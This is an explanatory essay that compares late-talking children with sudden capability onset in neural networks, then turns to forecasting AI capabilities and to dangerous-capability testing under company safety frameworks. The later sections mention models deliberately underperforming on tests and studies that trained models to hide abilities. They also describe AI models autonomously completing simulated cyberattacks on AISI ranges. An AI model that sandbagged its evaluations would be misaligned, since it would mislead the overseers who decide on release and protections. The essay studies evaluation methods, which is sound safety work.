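Some children say little because they have learned little. Thomas and Knowland (2014), in *Modeling Mechanisms of Persisting and Resolving Delay in Language Development*, used simulations to study why some of these children catch up and others do not. They trained 1,000 networks to form the past tense of 500 invented verbs that followed patterns like those in English. The networks differed in 16 settings, including their number of units, how fast they learned and how noisy their signals were. Each network received between 60 and 100 percent of the verbs, to represent homes with more or less varied speech.

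The researchers counted a network as delayed if its early score on regular verbs was more than one standard deviation below the average. Of the 287 delayed networks, 169 (59 percent) later reached the normal range, and 33 of those reached the upper half of the population. In a study of British twins, about 60 percent of two-year-olds at risk of language delay were no longer delayed at four.

Lasting delay came mainly from limited capacity. Networks with lasting delay had 22 hidden units on average, compared with 31 in networks without a delay, and their signals were noisier. Delay that resolved came mainly from low plasticity, meaning the network changed little with each experience. Such a network could still reach a good level with enough training.

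The two groups were hard to tell apart early on. A statistical model using their first scores correctly predicted the outcome for about 65 percent of the delayed networks. Adding all 16 settings raised this to 79 percent. Similar early behaviour can therefore have different causes, even in a simulation where researchers know every setting.

The networks whose delay resolved also tended to need a more precise output before it counted as a response. They may therefore have failed early on partly because their knowledge was too weak to produce a precise enough output. However, the networks with lasting delay needed equally precise outputs on average.

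The simulation also led to a new prediction that a richer environment should improve the outcome of children whose delay resolves, but make little difference to those whose delay persists, because their limited capacity prevents them from using the extra input. Thomas and Knowland tested this on past-tense scores from 198 British six-year-olds, using the parents' education and occupation as a rough measure of the home environment. For regular verbs, the link with family background differed between the two groups as predicted, but the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). When they added irregular verbs, which left fewer children with top scores, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.094). These results support the prediction only weakly, and the researchers also point out that a model can show that an explanation is possible but not that it is true.

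Colunga and Sims, whose work Sims and colleagues review, asked whether late talkers learn words differently. Most children learn to extend the name of a solid object to things of the same shape, and the name of a substance such as sand to things of the same material. These habits help them guess what a new word means.

Colunga and Sims gave each network the mix of nouns that one child knew, scaled to 100 words so that vocabulary size did not matter. The late talkers were children in the lowest quarter for vocabulary, a looser cutoff than the usual lowest tenth. All the networks with an early talker's vocabulary learned to group solid objects by shape, and most also learned to group substances by material. Most of the networks with a late talker's vocabulary learned the shape rule, but very few learned the material rule, and several wrongly applied the shape rule to substances.

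The researchers then tested toddlers aged 18 to 22 months. The early talkers used both rules. The late talkers used shape for solid objects but had no consistent rule for substances. Four of the nine wrongly used shape for substances too, as the researchers had predicted from the networks.

Nine children are too few to establish much. Small vocabularies also vary more by chance. If a child knows ten nouns, one more or one fewer substance word changes the share of substance words by about ten percentage points, and scaling the list to 100 words doesn't remove that chance difference. The model offers a reason why a slow start might make later words harder to learn, but it does not explain why a child who understands many words says so few.

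### How a steady rule produces a jump

None of these causes requires a sudden event. Munakata and McClelland describe a 1989 network that learned to predict which side of a balance scale would go down. Its answers changed in stages, much as children's do, although its learning rule stayed the same. One layer of connections had to represent the weights on the scale, and the next had to use that information. Neither layer could improve much until the other had begun to work, so progress was slow at first and then accelerated. Other researchers have argued that the model misses some features of children's transitions.

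Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived an equation for this kind of learning. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. It is a deep linear network, meaning that it has at least two layers of weights and only multiplies and adds. Each feature of the data, such as the distinction between animals and plants, has a strength *s*. After *t* epochs, a network with two layers has learned this much of it:

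*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

Here *a*₀ is the tiny amount present at the start, and τ sets the time scale and is larger when the learning rate is lower. A network with one layer follows a different curve, *s*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)), apart from a small term for its starting value. Suppose that *s* = 1, *a*₀ = 0.001 and τ = 100 epochs:

| Epoch | Learned with two layers | Learned with one layer |
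|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 63% |
| 200 | 5% | 86% |
| 300 | 29% | 95% |
| 400 | 75% | 98% |
| 500 | 96% | 99% |

The network with two layers seems to learn almost nothing for 200 epochs and then learns most of the feature in the next 200. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, derive the same curve from feedback between the layers. In the simplest case, the output depends on the product of two weights, and each weight changes in proportion to the size of the other. Both start at about 0.03, so even a large error hardly changes them. As they grow, they speed each other up. The amount learned, *a*, rises by 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/τ per epoch, which is about 250 times as fast when *a* is 0.5 as when it is 0.001.

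A smaller starting value makes the wait longer but does not make the rise quicker. If *a*₀ is one millionth, the network takes about 544 epochs instead of 198 to learn the first 5 percent. In both cases it then needs about 294 epochs to get from 5 to 95 percent. The smaller the starting value, the more abrupt the rise looks compared with the wait. *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* (2019), a summary of Saxe's thesis, notes that learning in deep networks is sensitive to the starting weights, unlike learning in shallow ones.

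The network learns stronger features first. With *a*₀ at 0.001, it half learns a feature of strength 1 after about 345 epochs and one of strength 0.5 after about 621. Broad distinctions are usually stronger in the data, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Children also seem to learn broad categories before narrow ones.

Learning broad categories before narrower ones can make a learner temporarily worse. In a network that Munakata and McClelland describe, the activation for "has leaves" in response to a pine tree first settled at about 0.45, the share of all items that had leaves. It rose to about 0.65 when the network had separated plants from animals but not pines from other plants, then fell towards zero, the correct answer in its training data. A confident mistake can therefore come from incomplete learning as well as from an old habit.

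In Saxe's equation, the network makes real progress during the flat period but has hardly any hidden competence. By epoch 100 it has learned seven times as much of the feature as it had at the start, but still less than 1 percent of it. Rewording the question would not reveal the rest, because the network hasn't learned it yet.

The theory assumes very small starting weights and items whose inputs are largely unrelated. It reproduces general patterns in how children learn concepts, but nobody has fitted it to a late talker's word counts. Nam and colleagues report that a similar model, fitted to the first skill, closely matched how an ordinary two-layer network learned a series of odd-or-even puzzles. But that model had the skills built in and only had to learn how much weight to give each one. Nam and colleagues also distinguish this delay from grokking, because there is no gap between success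 on the training examples and success on new ones.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Visible behaviour | Present beforehand | How researchers found it | How abrupt the onset was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla's faster late talkers | Few words at two | Normal understanding | Tests at the start of the study | A burst over several months |
| Children who reportedly spoke overnight | Few or no words | Unknown | Nobody tested them | Days, from family memories |
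| Lenneberg's boy | No speech | Understanding of complex sentences | Live and recorded instructions | He never began to speak |
| Network adding modulo 113 | Failure on new sums | A partial, growing rule | Filtering the output for known frequencies | A sharp improvement after about 8,000 flat epochs |
| Networks judging parity | Chance on new pairs | Almost no usable rule | Filtering the output for the known pattern | A sharp rise, about 50 epochs after the first sign of the rule |
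| Generators of small blue circles | Wrong pictures with ordinary prompts | The ability, from about step 6,000 | Exaggerated prompts and internal changes | About 2,000 steps later in some runs, never in others |
| Pythia models finishing a repeated string | Low probability for the right character | Parts that could use the right attention pattern | Transplanting patterns from a later checkpoint | Between neighbouring checkpoints |
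| Two-layer linear network in the worked example | Almost no response to a feature | A trace that grows steadily | An exact equation | About 290 epochs, after a wait of about 200 |

The evidence of substantial ability before the onset is strongest for the late talkers and the image generators. Even these two differ, because the generators could already make the picture, while the children had not shown that they could say the words they understood.

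### Limits of the comparison

A network that fails still produces an output for every input, but the output is wrong. A child can stay silent out of shyness, tiredness or lack of interest, and may speak to get something, such as a toy. The networks in these experiments have no such motives, so nothing in them corresponds to a child who could speak but would rather not.

The child also has to plan and carry out rapid movements of the mouth and tongue. This creates possible obstacles to speech that have no counterpart in a network whose output is a list of numbers.

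The training also differs. Grokking experiments repeat the same examples, so a network can memorise them instead of learning the rule. Children hear a constantly changing stream of sentences, which is closer to how language models are trained. Weight decay helps to explain why many grokking networks eventually stop relying on memorised answers, but the studies of late talkers did not measure anything comparable in children.

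Most of the networks also received the correct answer after every attempt. Li and Zhao (2013), in *Self-organizing map models of language acquisition*, point out that children do not get constant feedback on their speech errors. They favour models that group similar words and meanings without a teacher and that strengthen the link between a word and its meaning when the two occur together.

Researchers can also run experiments on networks that nobody could run on a child. Li and Zhao describe a simulation of 17 bilingual patients who had lost language after a brain injury. Each patient had received therapy in only one language, but the researchers could retrain the simulated patient in either one and compare the results. Lin and Wang could also restart their grokking networks from saved states as often as they liked. When a late-talking child finally speaks after months of therapy, nobody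 can see what would have happened without it.

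## Can an onset be predicted before it shows?

Most studies of late talkers have tried to predict whether a child will still have difficulties a few years later. AI researchers have tried to predict how large a model must be, or how long it must train, before it can do a task that today's models fail.

### Which late talkers catch up?

Clinicians judge a predictor by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of children with later difficulties whom it flags, and specificity is the share of children without later difficulties whom it does not flag.

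Bishop, Holt and colleagues (2012), in *Parental phonological memory contributes to prediction of outcome of late talkers*, followed 24 late talkers and 58 average talkers from 20 months to four years. The late talkers had said ten words or fewer at about 18 months, according to a parent's checklist. At four, seven of the late talkers (29 percent) and eight of the average talkers (14 percent) had a language impairment, meaning they did poorly on at least two of nine language measures despite normal nonverbal ability. More than half of the impaired children had therefore not been late talkers.

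Family history predicted impairment slightly better than late talking did. Excluding children with low nonverbal ability, 35 percent of those with a parent or sibling who had had language or reading problems were impaired at age four, compared with 13 percent of the rest. Among the late talkers alone, three of seven with such a family history were impaired, compared with four of 15 without one, but these numbers are too small to show a reliable difference.

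The best predictors were a test of the child's understanding at 20 months and the accompanying parent's ability to repeat made-up words. Children who later had an impairment scored 0.85 standard deviations lower on the comprehension test, but only 0.30 lower on their parents' reports of which words they understood. When Bishop and colleagues repeated the made-up words task at the second visit with a slightly different procedure, the parents' scores no longer predicted anything. The researchers suspect the original version partly measured attention.

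A formula combining both predictors cleared 59 of the 60 unimpaired children but flagged only 7 of the 15 impaired ones. Its one false alarm was a shy girl who had a broken arm when the researchers tested her, so her low scores may have understated what she knew. The 8 impaired children it missed had shown no sign of a problem at 20 months. A second formula, combining the comprehension test with family history, flagged 10 of the 15 impaired children and cleared 53 of the 60 others, a sensitivity of 67 percent and a specificity of 88 percent.

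These figures would look worse in a clinic that screened every child. If 70 of 1,000 children were going to have an impairment, a formula with the same accuracy would flag about 47 of them and about 109 children who would turn out fine, so fewer than a third of the flagged children would have an impairment.

Other studies also found that understanding predicts outcomes slightly better than speech does. The review *Developmental Language Disorder* describes a meta-analysis by Fisher in which late talkers' later spoken language correlated at 0.34 with their early understanding and 0.25 with their early spoken vocabulary. Those correlations account for about 12 and 6 percent of the variation. Fisher found no effect of family history, possibly because the studies recorded it in different ways. Screening tools vary in accuracy. One parents' checklist at age two had a sensitivity of 67 percent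 and a specificity of 94 percent, while a short British checklist had 50 and 67 percent.

Gesture may also help with prediction. According to ASHA, small studies from the early 1990s found that late bloomers had used more communicative gestures than late talkers who stayed delayed. The same review covers research linking pointing with the index finger at 12 months to language skills as late as six years. But these are differences between groups, and individual children may not fit them. Byrnes's son gestured inventively and seemed to understand very well, yet had an obvious delay at four.

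Predicting when a child will catch up is harder still. In an Italian study that the review describes, two groups of late talkers had a mild speech delay at 28 months. One group had caught up by 36 months, while the other took until about 48. A third group, who also had trouble understanding sentences at 28 months, was diagnosed with language disorder at 48 months. Poor understanding was a warning of lasting difficulty, but mild delay did not indicate when a child would recover. Fernald and Marchman found that late talkers who recognise words faster are more likely to catch up, but this doesn't predict when they will do so.

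### Testing a child with help

Most language tests record what a child can do alone, but in dynamic assessment the examiner helps the child during the test and records how they respond. *Validation and normative data for a new dynamic instrument* traces the idea to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who distinguished what a child can do independently from what the child can do with guidance. Two children with equal scores may differ in how much help they need to do better, and this difference may indicate what each will learn next.

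*Assessment Information for Predicting Upcoming Change in Language Production* (Olswang and Bain, 1996) compared dynamic assessment with ordinary tests to find out which children with delayed speech were ready to make immediate progress. *Dynamic assessment of word learning skills of preschool children* (Camilleri and Law, 2014) summarises the result: the children's response to help was consistently related to their later progress. The dynamic score was also closely associated with the gap between what a child understood and what the child could say.

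Camilleri and Law applied the method to understanding. They tested 40 children aged three to five whom doctors, parents and others had referred to an inner-city speech service. Each child first took a standard picture vocabulary test. The examiner then chose six words the child had got wrong and taught them in a posting game.

For each word, the child saw the target picture beside two pictures whose names the child already knew. The examiner asked for the new word and gave as much help as the child needed:

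- A child who found the picture straight away earned six points. This was possible without knowing the word, by reasoning that it must belong to the one unfamiliar picture.
- After a mistake, the examiner asked for the two familiar pictures and then for the new word again. Success at this stage earned three points.
- If the child still failed, the examiner turned the familiar pictures face down as the child identified them, so that only the right answer remained. This earned one point.

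Totals could range from 6 to 36. Guessing adds a lot of noise, since a child who picked at random whenever the new word came up would average about 19.

Six months later, Camilleri and Law repeated the vocabulary test with 37 of the children, none of whom had received therapy since. The original vocabulary score predicted the new one well, and adding the dynamic score improved the prediction significantly. The improvement was greatest for children who had started in the lowest quarter for their age, the group whose progress clinicians most need to predict. In earlier work with the same children, ordinary scores had not predicted how much help the low scorers would need.

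However, the evidence for dynamic tests is mixed, and much of it concerns diagnosis rather than forecasting. Peña, Iglesias and Lidz (2001) taught naming strategies to preschool children from varied cultural backgrounds. Test scores after the teaching and ratings of how the children responded to it distinguished typical children from those with low language ability better than the earlier test scores did. In *A new dynamic word learning task to diagnose language disorder*, French-speaking children learned new words from a shared storybook and received prompts when they could not recall them. The prompted scores were acceptably accurate in younger children, but less accurate than an ordinary test in older ones.

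### Predicting larger models by fine-tuning smaller ones

AI researchers have developed a similar method. They give weak models help and forecast from their response what stronger models will do without help.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, started from the problem that a model scoring at chance gives no trend to extend. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a weaker stage than prompting does, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear weaker still. They described the onset with a bent line:

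accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

Here the loss is the model's loss on ordinary text, *B* is the score of a model that cannot do the task, *E* is the loss below which accuracy starts to rise, and *A* is how steeply it rises. If *E* is 1.8, a model with a loss of 2.0 scores *B* and one with a loss of 1.7 scores higher. Fine-tuning might raise *E* to 2.1, so that the model with a loss of 2.0 also scores above *B*.

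Snell and colleagues fine-tuned many checkpoints on different amounts of data, *D*, and fitted a curve for how the onset moves:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

where *k*, α and *C* are constants. To predict the onset without fine-tuning, they followed the curve back until *D* equalled the handful of worked examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open language models. They fitted the curve using only models with 3 billion weights, then checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss at onset was within 0.1 of the actual loss at onset, a difference of about 10 percent in the typical probability a model gives to the next piece of text.

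Snell and colleagues then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the forecast would still work. For multiple-choice exam questions, it worked with models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for mathematical word problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions. For the word problems, one forecast failed between two that succeeded. They contrast these ranges with an OpenAI forecast made from models trained with 1,000 times less computation, but for an ability that smaller models already showed.

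Snell and colleagues knew the true onsets when they designed the method, and they compared several versions of the curve on these same four tasks, so its accuracy here probably somewhat overstates how well it would do on new tasks. They also applied it to a set of difficult programming problems, almost none of which the Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion weights, could solve. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no such model exists, so nobody can check the forecast.

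### Giving a model part of the solution

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, helped models in a way that more closely resembles Camilleri and Law's game. They showed a model part of a worked solution and asked it to finish the problem. One kind of hint reveals the first part of the solution, up to any chosen fraction. Another shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden. In both, the researchers can vary the help smoothly from none to everything, and small models that never succeed alone begin to succeed as it increases.

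A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size or training computation. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one formula to computation and help together. In its simplest form it is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃

*C* is the training computation on a logarithmic scale, *H* is the amount of help, and the three β values are constants. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. To forecast how a large model will perform without help, the researchers enter its value of *C* and set *H* to zero.

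Suppose, for example, that *C* counts tenfold increases in computation over the smallest model, and that the constants are 1.5, 6 and −5.5:

| Computation | No help | Half the solution | Three quarters of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 0.4% | 8% | 27% |
| 10 times more | 2% | 27% | 62% |
| 100 times more | 8% | 62% | 88% |
| 1,000 times more | 27% | 88% | 97% |

In this invented case, giving a model a quarter of the solution raises its score as much as a tenfold increase in computation. The smallest model's unaided score is nearly useless for forecasting, since on a test of 100 problems it would usually be zero or one. But its score with three quarters of the solution equals the unaided score of a model with 1,000 times the computation. Researchers can estimate how much computation a hint replaces by comparing a few small models, and can use that estimate to forecast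 if the relationship stays the same for larger ones. Hints may supply knowledge as well as reveal it, but this doesn't affect the forecast, which is of the score without hints.

Real models followed this pattern closely enough to be useful. Across several model families and three tests (school mathematics, competition mathematics and very hard questions from many fields), the hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 points for standard laws fitted only to unaided scores. In one case, the standard law was based on so little information from two small models that it predicted nearly 100 percent for a larger model that scored 12 percent. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

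The longest-range test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with the same recipe and increasing amounts of computation. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted their law to models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, then forecast the school mathematics score of a model trained with 10²³, or 1,000 times more. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9 percent. A standard law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations barely improved that forecast.

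For this forecast, the researchers replaced the written hint with a stronger model that had the solution in its prompt and influenced each word the small model chose. Written hints worked less well for forecasting this far ahead because the smallest models could hardly use them. Beyond a tenfold increase in computation, one kind of hint gave forecasts that were much too low and the other gave forecasts that were much too high, so the errors partly cancelled when the researchers averaged them.

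Adding training runs from different random starts also reduced the average error over nine forecasts for the largest Delphi model, from 10.2 points with mostly one run per size to 3.3 points. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that researchers can misplace an onset if they use only one run per size.

The main comparisons left out families in which every model scored zero on the unaided test, because predicting zero would be trivial. They therefore provide little evidence about false alarms, where the law predicts an ability that does not appear.

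### Alarms inside the network

Snell's and van Adrichem's methods predict which future model will have an ability. With a progress measure, developers might instead predict an onset during a training run, while they can still stop the run. In Nanda's grokking network, the progress measures changed thousands of epochs before performance did.

But Nanda and colleagues derived their progress measures from the finished network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internals, report that researchers typically obtain progress measures this way and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Such a measure shows that something was forming early, but it doesn't show that anyone could have recognised it at the time.

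General measures don't require knowledge of the finished mechanism, but they often give little warning. According to *ILDR* (2026), the overall size of a network's weights usually falls at or after grokking, and measures of the weights' complexity tend to change only shortly before it. Even Lin and Wang's measure, which they tailored to the parity task, changed only about 50 epochs beforehand.

An alarm also needs a threshold. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires a geometric signal to exceed both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum. The minimum is needed because a signal that starts near zero can easily grow tenfold by chance. Researchers can measure a threshold's false-alarm rate only on networks that never acquire the ability.

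Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, built such a test and fixed the rules before collecting data. It tested the ability to copy from earlier text, which depends on induction heads. Induction heads build on a simpler attention head that looks at the piece of text just before the current one. Howe trained 30 small transformers from different random starts and recorded when this simpler head formed.

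The head passed its threshold a median of 975 steps before the model could copy, or about 15 percent of the training up to that point. The 30 models formed the head in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on the training loss predicted this order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

Howe then tested the rule on new models without changing it. The rule predicted that copying would begin between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and it was right for all ten models with a wider design and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. Howe also trained models that could not learn to copy, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had a single layer, and none of them set off the alarm.

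Howe next designed a language in which looking at the previous word was useful even without copying. The simpler head formed even when the text gave the model no reason to copy, and the alarm went off falsely in all ten such models. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same time. The fixed delay also failed to hold when the training speed changed, so Howe instead predicted that copying would appear at about 1.19 times the step number of the alarm. For example, an alarm at step 5,000 predicts copying at about step 5,950. This rule was right for all five models in a further test.

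So an onset can be predicted, at least for one well-understood ability in small models, but the same work shows how easily alarms fail. For grokking networks trained on arithmetic, Howe found no alarm that kept false alarms to 5 percent, because some networks that never succeeded showed more apparent progress than those that later did. For networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, the alarm that best avoided false warnings stopped being useful when Howe changed how the networks trained.

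### From ordinary tests to dangerous capabilities

None of these three methods has been tested on a dangerous capability. Snell and colleagues' closest test was the forecast about programming problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try hints on safety evaluations, though they consider doing so especially worthwhile.

Barez and colleagues describe one forecast of harmful behaviour, by Jones and others. It uses a modest sample of requests to estimate how often a model will do something rare and harmful, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis, when it receives up to 1,000 times as many requests. This is useful to a company about to release a model, but it applies to a finished model and does not predict when a future one will gain an ability.

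Each method also requires information or examples that testers may lack for dangerous tasks. Testers must know which task to watch. Fine-tuning requires a few hundred examples of it, and hints require correct worked solutions, which don't exist for an attack that nobody has yet devised. For long computer tasks, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model continue from there. This would at least work for break-ins that experts or stronger models have already carried out.

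Forecasts across model sizes also need a series of similar models. Delphi was the only one of van Adrichem's five families that its developers had built for this purpose. Howe's alarm needs many runs of the same model, including some that cannot acquire the ability, but companies usually train their largest model only once. Howe suggests blocking the ability by removing the training data it requires or by restricting the network's design, and considers this possible in principle at any scale. Developers would still have to find an early sign of the ability inside the network, and nobody knows of one for most of the abilities that worry them.

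Where to set an alarm depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For screening toddlers, the review *Developmental Language Disorder* reports Law and colleagues' argument that avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every case. Barez and colleagues describe the opposite priority when forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular text, because a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a miss means training an expensive model that leaks the text. An alarm for dangerous capabilities would presumably also have to tolerate false alarms to avoid misses, so its users would have to accept stopping some training runs unnecessarily.

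## Does hidden competence undermine tests for dangerous capabilities?

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows everything it can do. The largest have published safety frameworks to guide that decision. A framework names certain dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and describes the protections a model needs once it reaches the threshold. A company can release a model with lighter protections if it fails the relevant tests, so the framework relies on the inference that a model that fails the tests lacks the capability.

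### From a failed test to a release

Anthropic's framework shows how hard it is to make that step precise. The first version, from 2023, set out the protections the company would need at each level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

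Anthropic needed a margin to detect dangerous capabilities in time, so it specified a sixfold buffer. A model that failed the tests should stay below the threshold even if its effective computation (training computation adjusted for better methods) grew sixfold. Anthropic planned to test again after each fourfold increase, which left some room to spare. It also specified that testers should use 1 percent of computing power for elicitation.

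Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024 because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specific methods go out of date and the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. After the change, testers had to match the effort they expected from potential attackers and estimate informally how further training would change the results.

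Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, the testers had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic considered the danger small because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions in future. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six so testers would not have to rush elicitation.

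Under a later version, Anthropic could release a model with its standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This became harder to establish as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

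Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, no longer commits the company to particular tests for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, the company must argue its case in Risk Reports every three to six months and publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed.

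OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for computer security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

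OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.6 Sol as High and announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a forthcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying Astra's release. Applying protections when a developer cannot rule out a capability is more cautious than waiting for the model to demonstrate it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, builds in a margin by setting an alert threshold below each critical level of capability. The threshold should be low enough that neither a model below it nor that model's successor could reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The company also aims to test models with the kinds of tools and supporting software that people will later build around them.

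### What a failed test does to the odds

How much a company should learn from a failure depends on two numbers. One is *π*, the probability before the test that the model has the capability. The other is *m*, the miss rate, which is the share of capable models that fail the tests. If a model without the capability never passes, Bayes' rule gives

probability that a model is capable after failing = *πm* / (*πm* + 1 − *π*)

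Suppose 20 of 100 models are capable. If the tests miss 30 percent of capable models, six of the 20 fail, along with the 80 that lack the capability. So six of the 86 failing models are capable, or about 7 percent. If the tests miss 80 percent of capable models, 16 of the 96 failing models are capable, or about 17 percent. The company then learns almost nothing from a failed test, because the chance that the model was capable was already only 20 percent before the test.

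| Capable models that the tests miss | Still capable after failing, if 20% were at the start | Still capable after failing, if 60% were at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 6% |
| 30% | 7% | 31% |
| 80% | 17% | 55% |

The last column matters because, before any testing, each new model is more likely than its predecessor to have a given capability. The same result on the same tests should therefore reassure a company less each year.

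A second test helps only if it can detect capable models that the first one missed. Two independent tests that each miss 30 percent of capable models will together miss 9 percent, and if a model fails both, the probability that it is capable falls from 20 percent to about 2 percent. But if both tests use the same poor prompts, a capable model that fails one will probably fail the other, and the probability stays close to the 7 percent that remained after the first test.

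Testers rarely know how often their tests miss an ability that a model has. They can estimate this rate by training models to hide a known ability and counting how often their elicitation methods recover it, as Greenblatt's and Taylor's teams did. The estimate will be too low if deliberately hidden abilities are easier to recover than other hidden abilities.

How much a failed test shows also depends on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For large *n*, this falls below 5 percent only when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. After ten failures, a true success rate as high as about 26 percent is still compatible with the results at that 5 percent threshold. After 100 failures, the limit is about 3 percent, and someone who made 100 more attempts with a model at that limit would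 have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

This calculation covers only the conditions of the test. A thousand failures with a bad prompt say nothing about a good one.

### Three ways to be wrongly reassured

A model sometimes fails a test of an ability it already has. Testers can address this with better elicitation, using good prompts, more time and attempts, and some fine-tuning on correct solutions. When researchers hid a model's coding ability, fine-tuning on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of it. A model might also underperform deliberately, which is one reason to use fine-tuning as well as different prompts.

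More elicitation does not help when a model lacks an ability at the time of testing but gains it with further training, or when the next model has it. The test result was correct but becomes outdated. A company can guard against this by testing more often, including during training, by forecasting, and by adding protections while the model is still well short of the threshold.

A new version of a model can differ enough from earlier ones to justify a retest. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.37). But the later checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model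 had done.

People can also add an ability after release by connecting the model to tools or fine-tuning it on their own data. Before release, testers can try the tools and fine-tuning that users are likely to use. After release, the company can limit who may fine-tune the model, watch for misuse, and test again when better tools appear.

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so once it is released, its developer cannot control who fine-tunes it or watch for misuse. The developer can still test the model again, but cannot withdraw it if the new tests reveal a danger. The developer therefore needs a margin large enough to cover everything people may do to the model for as long as they use it. The Decoder reports that on 70 computer-security tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the best closed models from four to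 five months earlier, although the gap was wider on longer simulated attacks.

These remedies cannot replace one another. A safety margin, for example, depends on the measured score. If poor elicitation has made that score too low, the model may already be over the threshold while appearing to be well below it.

### The range that GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve

AISI, a government body, runs some of its tests on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into on its own. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

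AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. The builders had left a weak route for models to find in The Last Ones, but they left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover its own way in.

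AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

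Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public versions, and that the models had no internet access. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began like an attacker who already had a foothold.

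Luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the models. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, two equally able models would produce three failures for Sol and eleven successes for GPT-6 Astra only about once in 364 times.

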